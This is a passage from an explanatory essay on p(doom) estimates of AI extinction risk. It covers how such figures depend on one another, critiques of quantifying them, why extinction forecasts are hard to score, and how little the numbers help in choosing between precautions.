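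Some estimates are also partly based on others. When Musk gave his figure in 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton. In a remark that MIRI quotes, Hinton said in April 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%. He explained that he usually gave 10–20% to take account of people who were less worried. Similar figures from several famous people are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

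### What such numbers can support

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from a researcher sounds like an expert measurement, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton largely agrees, and told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But a vague word like "serious" may mean a 1% risk to one person and a 30% risk to another, and giving numbers at least exposes the difference. Carlsmith gave numbers for this reason, though he asked readers to hold them "very lightly".

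Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to test a forecaster is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work well if the event is everyone's death. Survival could discredit very high estimates of extinction risk, but it would hardly distinguish moderate estimates from low ones. Suppose someone thinks the right figure for extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If humanity survives to 2036, the chance that 1% was right rises only from 50% to 52%. If the choice were between 1% and 90%, it would rise to 91%.

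The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would first cause a disaster far smaller than extinction, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. If such an event happens at all, both groups see an even chance that it comes by 2035. Researchers can check these forecasts within a normal career, but someone who predicts such disasters well may still be wrong about extinction.

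Even the low estimates are high enough to justify precautions. A 0.3% chance of losing 10% of humanity by 2030 amounts to about 2.5 million expected deaths. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Hubinger's ten-year figure, spread evenly, is below that threshold at a little over 5% per five years, but those frameworks were presumably not written for human extinction.

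It is much harder to use p(doom) to choose between precautions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the argument that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That number is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 5% to 4.9%. The argument depends on whether the institute would lower the risk by that much, which we can't learn from any p(doom) figure. RAND's researchers avoided probabilities and looked for capabilities that governments could monitor.

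A government considering a pause would need to know how the risk would change if it acted. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask AI models for forecasts under different policies, and Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Forecasts of this kind are especially hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy the government didn't choose.
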